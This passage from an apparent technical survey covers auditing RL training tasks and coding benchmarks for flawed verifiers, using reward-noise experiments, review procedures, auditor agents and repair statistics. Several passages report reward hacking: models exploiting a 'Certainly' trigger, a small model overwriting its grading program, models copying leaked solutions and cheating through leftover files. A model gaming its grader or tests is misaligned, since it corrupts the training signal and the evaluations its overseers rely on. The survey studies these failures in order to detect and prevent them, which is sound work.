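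Both pipelines start with the checks that take little effort, which makes sense. A more laborious review, such as having people look for shortcuts, fits better after the pass-rate filter. In LEGO-RL, reviewers would then have 2,699 tasks to check instead of 21,681, and they would have passing attempts to read.

### How much damage wrong rewards do

Researchers have trained models with many kinds of wrong reward, and the effect on performance ranges from almost no loss to complete failure. The table compares each result with training on clean rewards. These differences are only roughly comparable across studies because the models and benchmarks vary.

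| Error in the reward | Loss in final score |
|---|---|
| Random reversal of all the rewards in 20% of groups | Under 1 point |
| Random reversal of all the rewards in 30% of groups | 2 points |
| Reversed rewards on 40% of maths questions | 3.8 points |
| Rule-based checker that rejects some valid answers | 2.6 points |
| Weak tests for short Python tasks | 0.2 points |
| Answer keys that contain the model's own mistakes, on 10% of questions | 1.5 points |
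| The same, on all questions | 9.8 points |
| Reward for any answer that opens with "Certainly" | 21.3 points |

The first two results come from *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, which trained Qwen3 8B on short Python tasks. Reversing all the rewards in a group reverses every advantage. If this happens to 20% of groups, 80% of updates go in the right direction and 20% in the wrong one, so the model still gets 60% of the correct update on average. At 50%, the updates cancel out on average. The estimates are uncertain, and with 20% of groups reversed, the data are compatible with a drop of up to 2.9 points.

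Errors in single attempts did more damage than errors in whole groups. The best score was 0.900 with clean rewards, but fell to 0.864 when 10% of attempts had their rewards reversed and to 0.891 when 10% of whole groups did. One likely reason is that single errors turn harmless groups into harmful ones. If a flaky verifier wrongly passes 10% of bad attempts, a group of eight bad attempts has a 57% chance of containing at least one false pass. A lone false pass gets the full advantage of 2.65.

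*Rate or Fate?* combines false failures and false passes into one number, the share of valid solutions the verifier accepts minus the share of invalid ones it accepts. A verifier that accepts 80% of valid solutions and 10% of invalid ones scores 0.7. According to the theory, as Gupta and Joshi summarise it, the model learns more slowly as this number falls, stops learning at zero and gets worse below zero. False passes do more harm than false failures even when the number is the same. At 0.3, the trained model scored 14.6 when most errors were false passes and 16.0 when most were false failures, compared with 20.8 with clean rewards.

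An average over the whole training set can hide individual tasks with a negative number, such as one whose answer key contains a common mistake. The experiment with the model's own mistakes imitates this flaw well. The loss grew steadily with the share of wrong keys, and a method for correcting random errors did not help, even with the true error rates.

False failures usually deprive the model of a chance to learn. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) explains this for maths checkers that don't recognise equivalent answers. But a model can also adapt to false failures in unwanted ways. Gupta and Joshi describe a model that learned to answer in Chinese because the checker rejected its English answers.

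The strongest evidence that weak tests do little damage comes from *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*. The study trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 Python tasks twice, once with about three original tests per task and once with about 105 automatically generated tests per task. The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but the model trained with them scored only 0.20 points lower on held-out tasks, and the study's upper limit for this gap was 0.75 points. Nearly half of the 2,821 false passes the study examined contained code that was really wrong, so the gap was not small because the false passes were trivial.

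The false passes appeared from the first training steps and did not become more common, which suggests that the model was not learning to exploit the tests. Two more small models also showed little or no loss. But training lasted only 400 steps, and a larger model or one trained for longer might exploit the tests more.

The damage is much worse when a model can reliably produce whatever triggers the false reward. Besides the "python" experiment described earlier, Gupta and Joshi report one that rewarded any answer beginning with "Certainly". Accuracy stopped at 64.3% instead of reaching 85.6%. When a similar trigger worked only half the time, the model did not learn to exploit it. In another study, a small model learned to overwrite its grading program, did so in 99.9% of attempts, and ended up solving only 1.2% of its programming problems. Such models sometimes try to cheat, fail, return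 to legitimate solutions and later succeed at cheating, most often when legitimate solutions rarely earn rewards. A training set full of tasks that are too hard could therefore make cheating more likely.

Yao and colleagues saw a milder version of this with TermiGen, another collection of command-line tasks, of which GPT-5.4 judged only 10.1% clean. They gave partial credit for passing some tests. After supervised training on a narrow set of examples, the model learned to pass a few tests and stop early. Its scores rose on similar tasks but fell on other benchmarks. When they repeated the training with a model that had seen a wider range of examples, its scores on other benchmarks improved, so the harm done by flawed tasks can depend on the model.

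A model's score can rise even when the rewards are flawed. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on a maths benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. The gains mostly disappeared on a newer benchmark and did not carry over to Llama models. Researchers still disagree about the cause, and one suggestion is that the Qwen model had already seen the test questions. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model. None measured how verifier errors affect training on long agent tasks, so the comparison by Yao and colleagues is among the closest evidence.

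### What to watch during training

Each epoch, or full pass through the training set, gives a new pass rate for every task without extra compute. A sudden jump can mean that the model has found a shortcut, but small changes are mostly noise. In one LEGO-RL run, the pass rate rose on 1,135 tasks between the first and last sampled epochs and fell on 471. The median rise was two passes in eight. If a task's true pass rate stays at 50%, its measured pass rate will still change by at least that much, up or down, about 45% of the time.

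A rise of six or more passes is a better threshold. At a constant pass rate of 50%, where chance variation is greatest, a rise this large happens about 0.2% of the time, or in about six of 2,699 tasks. Many rises this large will be real learning, so the auditor should compare a pass after the rise with a failure before it. If the new passes share a suspicious step, such as opening an unrelated file, the shortcut tests described earlier can show whether that step explains them.

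Some exploits spread too gradually to cause a jump. A trainer can catch these by comparing the training reward with scores on a small set of tasks that have much stronger tests. In two of the studies that Gupta and Joshi review, the reward and the true score diverged only after about 250 steps in one and 450 in the other, so a comparison made early in training would have missed the problem.

An audit before training can catch false passes that are common from the start, which both methods will miss. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* sampled 16 solutions per task from the untrained model and counted those that passed the original tests but failed stronger ones. These counts predicted which tasks would later give false rewards, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Gupta and Joshi report that repairing the 18 worst sets of tests removed about half of the false rewards. The audit needs stronger tests,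 but the trainer can start by writing them for a sample of tasks.

When pass rates fall suddenly across many tasks, the infrastructure usually needs checking. In one of Du and colleagues' runs, the score on held-out tasks dropped from 0.556 to 0.150. Only 60 of 172 attempts had reached the verifier, because the environments were failing to start.

Tasks that still have no passes after the model has improved are more likely to be flawed, for the same reason as the last unsolved tasks in an ageing benchmark. If a task has no passes in 24 attempts, eight in each of three epochs, its average pass rate over that period is probably below 12%. The auditor should start with tasks that resemble ones the model has learned to pass, such as other tasks from the same project, because difficulty is less likely to explain those failures.

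Trainers should also retest the tasks they discarded. A task with a true pass rate of 10% has a 66% chance of failing all four screening attempts, so the filter discards many potentially useful tasks. The tasks it keeps become less useful as the model improves. In LEGO-RL's OpenHands run, the share of groups whose attempts all passed or all failed rose from 44.7% in the first epoch to 51.4% in the last, mainly because the model had mastered more tasks. The initial 44.7% is high for a set chosen to avoid such groups, probably because a different model did the screening and made only four attempts per task.

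If the unscreened pool is typical, solvers failed every attempt at nearly 16,000 of LEGO-RL's 21,681 candidates. Retesting each of these tasks with four more attempts would take about 16,000 hours of machine time, based on the training average of about 15 minutes per attempt. Testing a random sample of 300 the same way would take about 300 hours. If solvers now pass 30 of them at least once, roughly 10% of the discarded tasks have probably become useful, and a full retest may be worthwhile. A sample is worth testing when uniform groups become noticeably more common, or when the trainer changes the model, the scaffold or the time limit.

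Some discarded tasks may be useful sooner if the model gets help. In *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) gave a model written descriptions of the important parts of visual tasks, and its average score rose from 13.5 to 31.7. They then trained with such help and gradually removed it. The model can learn from a pass with help, but the trainer should record what the help contained. If it supplied a fact missing from the instruction, the task still needs review.

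## Reviewing flagged tasks by trajectory, auditor agent and human expert

Dan and colleagues call a task valid if every solution that satisfies the instruction passes and every other solution fails. A single counterexample therefore shows that a task is flawed. Reviewers look for one in each flagged task, and clear the task only if they search seriously and find none.

### The order of a review

The reviewer first reads only the instruction and writes down what a correct solution must do and which details the instruction leaves open. The reviewer reads the tests, the reference solution and the reason for the flag afterwards, because hindsight makes missing details look obvious. For example, once a reviewer knows that the tests for pylint-4551 import a function called `get_annotation`, it is hard to judge fairly whether a programmer could have guessed the name.

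Next, the reviewer opens the tests and lists everything they require. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) provides a prompt for model judges that also works as a checklist for people. The judge marks each requirement as stated in the instruction, settled by convention or existing code, or open. For each open requirement, it must describe a reasonable correct solution that would fail, or explain why there isn't one. In django-16667, for example, a date-entry widget crashes when a request contains a very large year. The instruction only requires fixing the crash, but the test accepts only "0-0-0" as the widget's output. A solution that returns the submitted values, as the widget already does with other invalid dates, would be reasonable but would fail.

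The reviewer should read the reason for the flag only at this point. Aggarwal and Hu asked a model to loosen the tests of 108 flagged tasks and allowed it to leave fair ones unchanged. It left 26 tasks unchanged when it couldn't see the judges' reasons, but only 15 when it could. The reasons may have described real flaws, but a reviewer who starts with them can't easily tell whether they found a real flaw or just believed what they had read.

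The reviewer should next read the failed attempts alongside the verifier's logs, because a verifier can fail a correct solution. In a task from Flipt, a tool for switching software features on and off, every correct solution changes a configuration file that the hidden tests also change. SWE-Bench Pro's old verifier could not apply its own change on top of the solver's, so it recorded a fail. According to Dan and colleagues, clashes like this caused 44 failed runs across two solvers.

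If a failed attempt looks correct, the reviewer can turn its log into an alternative solution and step through it, as Bercovich suggests. The reviewer can then change the one disputed detail, such as a function name, and rerun the tests. If the edited solution passes, that detail alone caused the failure.

Another option is to loosen the disputed test and leave the solution unchanged. Aggarwal and Hu had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the tests of flagged tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and 61% of 2,186 previously failed solutions then passed. But weaker tests let more solutions through even when the original tests were fair. When the team forced the model to loosen a requirement on tasks that neither judge had flagged, 29% of 417 failed solutions passed. Most of the passing solutions came from five tasks, and in four of those tasks, the solutions that the team inspected fixed the reported problem but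 missed a related case. A pass on a loosened test therefore doesn't prove that a solution is valid, and the reviewer still has to compare the solution with the instruction.

In the last step, Dan and colleagues' engineers recorded in writing whether each claim held, partly held or did not hold, and cited the file and line that supported their view. High-priority flags got a second independent review and a third check by the project team. The 23 engineers spent 404 hours on 200 flagged tasks, or about two hours per task. They rejected the flags on 45 tasks, and 26 of the rejected flags were for instructions that supposedly gave away the solution.

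### Whether solvers fail at the intended difficulty

A task's author usually has an idea of why it is hard. Bercovich asks whether solvers fail for that reason, a check he calls crux alignment. Suppose an author says a task is hard because the solver must find a bug that appears only when two programs run at the same time. If every failed attempt finds and fixes the bug but then writes its report in the wrong format, the task is hard for the wrong reason. The author then has to change the instruction, the environment or the claim about what is hard. SWE-bench tasks come without such a claim, so the reviewer has to write one from the reference solution before reading the attempts.

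Bercovich gives no statistical reason for his batches of five attempts, but five is a sensible number for a first comparison of failures. If half of a task's failures stop at the same flaw, there is only a 3% chance that five failed attempts will all miss it. That chance rises to 33% if only a fifth of the failures stop there, so another five attempts are worth running when the first five failures have nothing in common.

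When all the failures stop at the same step and the reviewer can't tell whether the verifier is unfair, Bercovich suggests temporarily adding hints to the instruction, including the method to use. If the solver then passes, the difficulty was in choosing the method, and the verifier is fair to solvers that choose it. If the solver still fails, the verifier needs a closer look. The hints should leave out any detail that only the tests reveal, because including it would hide the flaw the reviewer is looking for.

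The reference solution can also expose a flaw. If a task asks for a diagnosis, its reference solution should run commands that find the fault before fixing it. If the solution goes straight to the fix, the task's author may be relying on something the solver cannot find out. Bercovich's example is an encryption task whose reference solution already has the key.

### One task from flag to verdict

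SWE-Bench Pro contains a task from Vuls, a program that checks computers for software with known security holes. The solver has to add support for listing the applications installed on a Mac. The original instruction said to preserve application names exactly as returned, trimming only whitespace. Every solver that Dan and colleagues ran on the original version failed, so the task had an all-fail pattern.

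The hidden test supplies an application at `/System/Applications/Sample.app` whose name fields can't be read. The test accepts only `Sample` as the name. A reviewer who thought about unreadable names before opening the test might have listed `Sample`, `Sample.app` or an empty name as reasonable results.

Solvers failed in two ways:

- **Attempt A** fell back on the name of the application's folder and reported `Sample.app`.
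- **Attempt B** copied the error message from the failed read into the name field.

Attempt B points to a mistake by the solver, since an error message is not an application's name. A reviewer who read only this attempt could easily conclude that the task is sound. Attempt A points to a flaw in the task. Keeping the folder's name unchanged fits the instruction to preserve names. The reference solution removes `.app`, but the instruction doesn't mention removing it.

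Attempt A could still contain other errors. To find out, the reviewer adds a line that strips `.app` and reruns the tests. If the edited attempt passes, the written verdict could read:

> The task is flawed because its test enforces an unstated requirement. When the name fields are unreadable, the test accepts only `Sample`, but the instruction requires preserving names and does not mention removing `.app`. Attempt A reports `Sample.app` and passes after a one-line change that strips the suffix. Attempt B fails because of its own error, so it does not affect the verdict.

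Attempt B doesn't show that the task is sound, because the verifier still rejects a valid solution. The failures also depend on guessing what to do with a suffix, while the task was presumably meant to test collecting and interpreting the application data.

Dan and colleagues' engineers reached the same conclusion. They changed the instruction to say the solver should remove the `.app` extension, and all five systems they tested then passed. They also added that unreadable fields must be empty. This suggests they thought the instruction was also partly to blame for Attempt B's failure, since a very literal reader could take "exactly as returned" to include an error message.

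### OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro

In July 2026, OpenAI published its audit of SWE-Bench Pro. An automated filter had flagged 286 of 731 tasks, and two groups separately reviewed the flagged tasks.

One group consisted of investigator agents built on Codex. They could run the tests, read the attempts and search the project's code, where nearby conventions often supply details that the instruction leaves out. The agents audited each task several times independently. A researcher then read their summaries and made the final decision.

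The other group were experienced software engineers, five per task, whom OpenAI had trained on the benchmark's goals and the types of flaw. Each engineer formed a view from the instruction, the tests and the reference solution before seeing the filter's analysis. The engineers then chose a label and a severity rating based on concrete evidence, and sent disagreements and uncertain cases for further review.

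| | Agents with a researcher | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks judged broken | 200 | 249 |
| Share of the 286 flagged tasks | 70% | 87% |
| Share of all 731 tasks | 27.4% | 34.1% |
| Share of all 731 tasks with tests that check too little as the main flaw | 4.1% | 9.4% |

OpenAI's headline estimate of about 30% lies between the two results. OpenAI also reports that the engineers' judgments overlapped with the agents' flaw categories in 74% of cases. That figure concerns the type of flaw, not whether the task was broken, although The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* presents it as general agreement between the two groups.

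OpenAI does not report how often the agents and engineers agreed on whether a task was broken, but its totals put the figure between 57% and 83%. If the engineers confirmed all 200 of the agents' verdicts, the two groups agreed on 237 of the 286 tasks, or 83%. If the verdicts overlapped as little as possible, they agreed on 163, or 57%. The true figure is probably near the top of this range, because OpenAI says "not broken" was not the engineers' most common label for any flagged task.

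The engineers said more than twice as often as the agents did that a task's tests check too little. They were also more likely to give a task several labels. One plausible reason for the gap is that false passes leave little evidence. The reviewer has to think of behaviour that no test covers, then imagine an incomplete solution that would pass.

Neither group reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had not flagged. OpenAI counts all of them as sound when it divides by 731. If the engineers were right about their 249 tasks, the true share of broken tasks is at least 34%. It would be 40% if a tenth of the unflagged tasks were also broken. Because the engineers saw only flagged tasks, the audit also can't show how often they would have called an ordinary task broken. Mixing in a random sample of unflagged tasks, without telling the engineers which were which, would have helped with both problems.

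OpenAI also had an interest in the result, since it reports its own models' scores on coding benchmarks, and attributing failures to flawed tasks makes a developer's low scores look better. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in Codex had scored only 31 points on SWE-Bench Pro, compared with 64 to 84 on other tests. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, had already dropped the benchmark from its coding index in June because some models copied solutions from the projects' history. After the firm substituted another test, GPT-5.5 in Codex rose from 65 points to 76 on the index and overtook Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code.

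The strongest support for OpenAI's main conclusion comes from employees of Scale AI, which built SWE-Bench Pro and so had the opposite interest. Several of them worked with Dan on the repaired version, which changed or removed 480 of the 731 tasks. This makes it hard to argue that OpenAI invented the problem, although the exact share of broken tasks is still uncertain.

### Auditor agents

Auditor agents can review far more tasks than people can. Wang and colleagues ran their auditor, Auto Benchmark Audit, on 168 benchmarks. One agent downloads a benchmark's files and records where to find each task's instruction, tests, environment and reference solution. A second agent, Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, opens those files and looks for conflicts between them. It reads only the task in static mode, and also reads solvers' attempts and the test results in trajectory mode.

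For each finding, the agent names the type of issue, cites the file that supports it, explains why it matters and suggests a fix. To rate severity, it judges whether most of five hypothetical competent developers, given the instruction, could reliably write a solution that passes the tests. An issue is minor if a developer could work out what the tests require with some effort. It is major if no amount of expertise would make up for the missing or misleading information. A hard task with a clear instruction has no issue. Because the developers are hypothetical, the rating is one model's guess at what OpenAI measured with five real engineers.

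An audit in static mode costs about $0.60 per task. The agent reported major issues in 25.7% of tasks (8,819 of 34,285) and only minor issues in another 15.1%. Wang and colleagues sampled most of the larger benchmarks, often taking 200 tasks from each, so the 25.7% isn't the share of flawed tasks across the full benchmarks. The rate of major issues was lowest in mathematics (13.2%) and coding (14.1%), and highest in medicine (41.5%) and safety (42.2%).

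People then checked some of the findings. Findings received partial credit in the table if they came close to a real problem but didn't identify it exactly.

| Findings checked | Number | Confirmed | Confirmed, with partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major, static mode, 12 benchmarks | 56 | 73% | 91% |
| Minor, static mode, 12 benchmarks | 30 | 63% | 83% |
| Major, trajectory mode, SWE-bench Verified | 25 | 92% | 96% |

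The samples are small, so for the 56 major findings, the 95% interval around 73% runs from about 60% to 83%. A larger problem is that the 12 benchmarks include none of the medical or safety benchmarks, which supplied 3,310 of the 8,819 tasks with major issues. Nobody has shown that the agent is equally reliable on those benchmarks.

To estimate recall, Wang and colleagues compared the agent's findings with 21 issues that Terminal-Bench 2's maintainers had fixed independently. In trajectory mode, the agent found 14 of them and came close on three more. It missed leftover files that let solvers cheat on one task. The comparison can't show how many flaws both the agent and the maintainers overlooked.

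Static mode seems to miss more flaws than trajectory mode. It reported major or minor issues in 57 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's engineers had found serious flaws in about 82 of the 138 tasks they reviewed, so if they were right, static mode missed at least 25 flawed tasks. Across several benchmarks, static mode rated as major only 53% of the issues that trajectory mode rated major, so an auditor who already has solvers' attempts should give them to the agent.

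Excluding flagged tasks can change scores substantially, but how much depends on which issues count. The leading system on SWE-bench Verified rose from 79.2% to 84.1% after Wang and colleagues removed tasks with major issues, and to 90.8% after they also removed those with minor issues. More than half of the total gain therefore came from the tasks with minor issues, which a determined expert could supposedly have solved. The top three systems kept their ranks, but others moved by up to eight places. On Terminal-Bench 2, removing both groups of tasks raised the average score by 9.6%. On DABstep, a data-analysis benchmark, it added about 13 points.

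Removing hard tasks accounts for part of these gains. Wang and colleagues found that trajectory mode also flagged tasks that solvers had passed, so it wasn't just flagging failures. A better control would have removed the same number of equally hard unflagged tasks and compared the gains.

An auditor that looks for only one kind of flaw can be more accurate at finding it. Aggarwal and Hu's two model judges look only for tests that are too strict, and they flag a task only when both agree. They flagged 89% of 112 tasks whose tests earlier human audits had found too strict, and 4% of 94 tasks that appeared to be fair. These were clear cases, however, and the judges' accuracy on borderline tasks is unknown.

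Audits of the same 731 tasks in SWE-Bench Pro have produced very different totals.

| Audit | Tasks | What it counted |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, static mode | 85 (12%) | Major issues; another 142 tasks had only minor issues |
| OpenAI, agents with a researcher | 200 (27%) | Broken tasks |
| OpenAI, engineers | 249 (34%) | Broken tasks |
| Aggarwal and Hu | 258 (35%) | Tests that are too strict |
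| Dan and colleagues | 480 (66%) | Any repair specific to the task, or removal |

Much of the spread comes from different definitions of a flawed task. Wang and colleagues' agent checks whether most competent developers would pass, while Aggarwal and Hu's judges check whether every reasonable solution would. The agent could therefore accept a test that requires the most common of three sensible choices, and the judges could still flag it. Dan and colleagues' total is the highest partly because it includes 223 tasks where the only specific change was to grading files, and 15 where the engineers reworded or added to an instruction without fixing a defect.

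An older and simpler approach uses a single model as a first-pass reviewer. In 2025, Truong and colleagues gave OpenAI's o1 the first 100 questions of GSM8K, with the answer key and several models' responses. For each question it flagged as flawed, o1 named the type of flaw and gave a short reason, so a person only had to check the reason. They reported 98% precision.

That result is weak evidence about harder reviews. Strong models had solved almost all of GSM8K, and 28 of the roughly 30 flawed questions had grading faults like the rejected "$7.00". Only one was ambiguous, and one had a wrong answer key. The reported 98% precision is also slightly puzzling. With 30 flawed questions, a single false alarm would reduce precision to 97%, so the 98% may be the share of all 100 verdicts that were right. The paper doesn't report how many flawed questions o1 missed.

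### Judgments that still need a person

Reviewers can agree often just because most cases have the same answer. Many studies therefore report kappa, which corrects for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. Dong and colleagues had two groups of people and two models judge 104 failure verdicts on computer-use tasks. The human groups agreed on 85.6% of them. The published figures imply about 65% agreement by chance, so kappa is (0.856 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65), or 0.59. *ELT-Bench-Verified* (2026), an audit of a benchmark for data-pipeline tasks, measured agreement on whether the solver or the benchmark had caused each failure.

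| Reviewers | Question | Cases | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators in *ELT-Bench-Verified* | Is the solver or the benchmark at fault? | 50 | 0.85 |
| The same annotators | Which of 14 causes applies? | 50 | 0.76 |
| Aggarwal and Hu's two models | Are the tests too strict? (clear cases) | 206 | 0.82 |
| The same models | Are the tests too strict? (all of SWE-bench Verified) | 500 | 0.61 |
| The same models | Are the tests too strict? (all public SWE-Bench Pro tasks) | 731 | 0.62 |
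| Dong and colleagues' two human groups | Is the failure verdict wrong? | 104 | 0.59 |
| Pairs of one human group and one model | Is the failure verdict wrong? | 104 | 0.19 to 0.32 |

Dong and colleagues found low kappas partly because they deliberately included every case where the two models disagreed. Even so, the differences are large enough to change an audit's result. The rate of wrong verdicts was 7.7% according to one model and 20.2% according to one human group. By the same formula, the kappa between the engineers and the agents on SWE-Bench Pro can be at most 0.51, given OpenAI's totals.

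Much of the disagreement is about whether a solver could reasonably infer a requirement. A model can list the details that an instruction leaves open, but it can misjudge what a competent person would take for granted. Bercovich describes a model judge that called an instruction insufficient because a test assumed a person was less than three metres tall. Even when a model is right that a detail is open, that may not make the task flawed. Aggarwal and Hu's model judges flagged four tasks that human annotators had cleared and nearly all the top solvers had passed. In each one, the instruction did leave a real choice open, such as the order of a list. Whether this is a flaw depends on whether the task has to accept every reasonable solution or only those that competent people are likely to write. The people responsible for the benchmark have to decide this before the review starts, or reviewers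 will apply different standards.

Someone who knows the field, or has a good source, should also confirm suspected errors in specialist answers before anyone changes the answer key. Models can evidently find such errors. According to one answer in MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of questions about images, Fra Angelico painted an *Annunciation* for a royal palace. Wang and colleagues' agent identified the picture as a fresco in a Florentine convent, and a human reviewer agreed.

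Bercovich says that Terminal-Bench once assigned reviewers more or less at random. These reviewers were good at tidying tasks, but that couldn't fix a task based on a bad idea. He now wants reviewers who could solve the task and have built tasks before. Subject experts who haven't built tasks are good at finding problems but can rarely certify that a task is sound, because they may not anticipate all the ways a solver could reach the answer or cheat. If no reviewer has both kinds of knowledge, a subject expert can check the answer while someone experienced in testing agents checks the verifier.

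People also have to settle disputes, commonly when a reviewer says the instruction is incomplete and the task's author replies that the missing detail is standard in the field. Bercovich requires the author to cite an authoritative source. He also suggests adding the disputed detail to the instruction and running the solvers again. If the task goes from very hard to very easy, it was mainly testing whether solvers knew that detail, so it is a weak task regardless of who was right.

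When the auditor agent and the human expert disagree, the final record should explain why one was overruled. Wang and colleagues describe a task in which solvers had to find sources for a spreadsheet and prefer official ones. Their agent reported that, for one entry, the verifier accepted only a link to a private individual's copy of some software. A human reviewer rejected the finding, but the paper doesn't give the reviewer's reason, so outsiders can't tell whether the task is sound.

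## Repairing or removing tasks and estimating what was missed

Once reviewers confirm a flaw, someone has to decide whether to repair the task, remove it, or keep it and label it as uncertain. The choice matters less for training sets, because developers can usually generate more tasks and lose little by discarding a doubtful one. A benchmark is designed to cover particular subjects and difficulty levels, so removing any task changes what it measures.

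### Choosing between repair and removal

A task is worth repairing when a reviewer can establish what the correct task would be and the repaired version still tests what its author intended. One task in Terminal-Bench 2.0 asked for PostgreSQL, but its tests expected output from Spark SQL, a different database system. The maintainers rewrote the task to use PostgreSQL throughout. In version 2.1, Terminal-Bench (2026) repaired 28 of the 89 tasks and removed none. No solver had previously passed several of the repaired tasks, but every task in the set now has at least one pass. Deleting the all-fail tasks would have discarded good tasks that needed only a small fix.

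Removing a task makes more sense than repairing it when its basic idea is flawed, its solution has leaked, or a repair would amount to writing a new task. Of the eight tasks that Terminal-Bench removed from version 4.0, two had public solutions and two had unresolved quality or compatibility problems. Two more were saturated, meaning every model in the latest generation passed them five times out of five. A saturated task may be sound, so a record of removals should list it separately from the flawed ones.

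Sometimes reviewers can't tell whether a task is flawed. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) revises Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions across many subjects. Subject experts judged each question and answer, several models made eight attempts at each question, and internal reviewers weighed the results. They kept 668 questions unchanged. For flawed questions that looked repairable, two independent teams of experts each proposed a repair, and internal experts chose one or combined them, which produced 1,143 repaired questions. The other 689 stayed in the set, each labeled with the source of the doubt and the kind of expert who could settle it.

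Zhai and colleagues allowed only the edits a question needed and rejected repairs that would substantially change what it tests. That rule can be hard to apply, as with a question about speculative decoding, which speeds up a language model by having a second model draft text for it to accept or reject. The question asked for the expected acceptance rate when the same model both drafts and checks the text. The original answer was less than 1, because graphics chips do the arithmetic slightly differently in drafting and checking. The reviewers changed it to exactly 1, as the theory predicts, but the question's author may have wanted to test whether solvers knew about the hardware effect. Adding "ignoring rounding errors" to the question would have made the new answer indisputable but the question easier.

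Dropping the uncertain questions would have changed the mix of subjects. The team attempted repairs only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where experts can usually settle the answer. Doubtful questions from engineering and the humanities mostly ended up in the uncertain group. A benchmark's owner can make the effect visible by reporting scores with and without the uncertain questions.

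On the text-only questions, seven models' scores rose by 8 to 12 percentage points after the revision. On questions whose wording or answer had changed, their scores rose from 8–20% to 43–52%. All seven models now score higher on these questions than on the full revised set. Many of these may have been fairly easy questions that models failed only because the answer key was wrong. But models also helped to find the flaws and suggest repairs, so some new answers may have shifted towards the answers models tend to produce. Independent experts could test this by solving a sample of the repaired questions without seeing the new answers.

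### What FACET's repairs show

*FACET* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that generates command-line training tasks and automatically repairs faulty ones. When a task fails validation, the system uses the execution record to decide whether the instruction, environment, reference solution or verifier is at fault, and repairs only that part. It discards the task if five rounds of repair don't work.

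| Outcome of validation | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Valid at first | 2,856 |
| Valid after repair | 3,222 |
| Discarded | 1,368 |
| Total | 7,446 |

Repair made 70% of the initially failing tasks valid, and repaired tasks make up more than half of the final 6,078. But "valid" means only that the environment builds and that two control runs, the reference solution and an empty attempt, give the right results, so Pylint-4551 would count as valid.

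Repeated repair also makes a passing control run weaker evidence, because the system keeps editing until the run passes. If the verifier rejects the reference solution, the system can change the verifier to match the solution's behavior, even if that behavior is wrong.

The same problem affects Shi and colleagues' comparison of ways to generate tasks. When their system wrote the solution before the verifier, 46 of 99 tasks were valid at first, compared with 22 of 91 when it wrote the verifier first. Shi and colleagues conclude that writing the solution first improves the match between solution and verifier. It probably does, but a verifier written with the solution in view is more likely to accept that solution whether or not it would accept other correct ones.

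Other checks on the verifiers were limited. Before validation, the FACET team excluded 58 candidates, under 1% of those at that stage, for faults such as weak verifiers and ambiguous instructions. A model reviewing *ProbeAgent*'s tasks rejected 58% of the rounds that had passed similar control runs. The two systems differ, but the gap suggests that FACET's screening missed many faults. When comparing generation methods, the team tried incomplete solutions on only seven of the 99 tasks from the method it adopted. It tried them on 95 tasks from another method, and the verifier accepted an incomplete solution in nine.

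An auditor could next examine the failed attempts, starting with those that missed only one or two checks, and see whether the instruction mentions each missed requirement. FACET's tasks have 23 checks on average, and a solver must pass all of them. DeepSeek-V4-Pro passed 89% of the individual checks but only 21% of the tasks, and 54% of its failed attempts missed just one or two checks. Shi and colleagues attribute this to solvers overlooking small requirements, but a check for something the instruction never mentions would produce the same pattern. If each check independently had a 2% chance of being unfair, 37% of tasks with 23 checks would contain at least one unfair check.

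Training on 1,200 successful attempts at these tasks raised three models' scores on Terminal-Bench 2.1 by 7 to 8 points, so the set is useful despite these doubts. But we can learn little about false failures from this result, because the training data included no failed attempts.

### Why reviewing only failures biases scores

Auditors often start with failures, and removing the flawed tasks they find there can make a benchmark less accurate. Suppose a benchmark has 80 sound tasks and a model passes 48 of them, for a true pass rate of 60%. The benchmark also has ten broken tasks whose verifiers reject everything and ten whose verifiers accept everything.

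| Tasks kept | Passes | Score |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 58 | 58% |
| Without the ten that reject everything | 58 of 90 | 64% |
| Without either kind of broken task | 48 of 80 | 60% |

The raw score is only two points too low because the two kinds of flaw partly cancel out. Removing only the tasks that reject every submission eliminates the downward error but leaves the upward one, so the resulting score is less accurate than the raw score.

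The remaining error is the number of tasks that accept everything times the model's true failure rate, divided by the number of tasks left, here 10 × 0.4 / 90, or 4.4 points. A weaker model that passes only 20% of the sound tasks would gain 10 × 0.8 / 90, or 8.9 points, and score 29%. One-sided cleaning therefore inflates weak models' scores more and makes the gap between models look smaller than it is.

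Scores can rise after cleaning even if the cleaning didn't work. Part of the gains that Wang and colleagues reported after removing flagged tasks could come from false passes that weren't removed. This bias should be smaller on questions with exact answers, such as most mathematics questions, because a wrong solution rarely matches the key. It's more of a concern for programming tasks, where weak tests can accept many different wrong programs.

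To avoid the bias, an auditor has to look for false passes as carefully as for false failures. That means also reviewing tasks that some or all solvers pass. An auditor who can review only the failures should publish the cleaned score as a likely overestimate.

### Estimating how many flaws were missed

Precision is easy to measure because reviewers read the flagged tasks anyway. Recall also depends on the flawed tasks that nobody flagged, so reviewers have to read a random sample of unflagged tasks too.

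Suppose an audit flags 100 of 1,000 tasks and reviewers confirm that 60 are flawed. The auditor then draws 50 of the 900 unflagged tasks at random, and reviewers find flaws in three of them, or 6%. If the same rate holds for all 900, the audit missed about 54 flawed tasks, and the whole set contains about 114. Recall is then 60 / 114, or about 53%.

That estimate is very uncertain. With three flawed tasks in 50, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is 1.2% to 16.6%. The audit could therefore have missed between 11 and 149 flawed tasks, which puts its recall between 29% and 84%.

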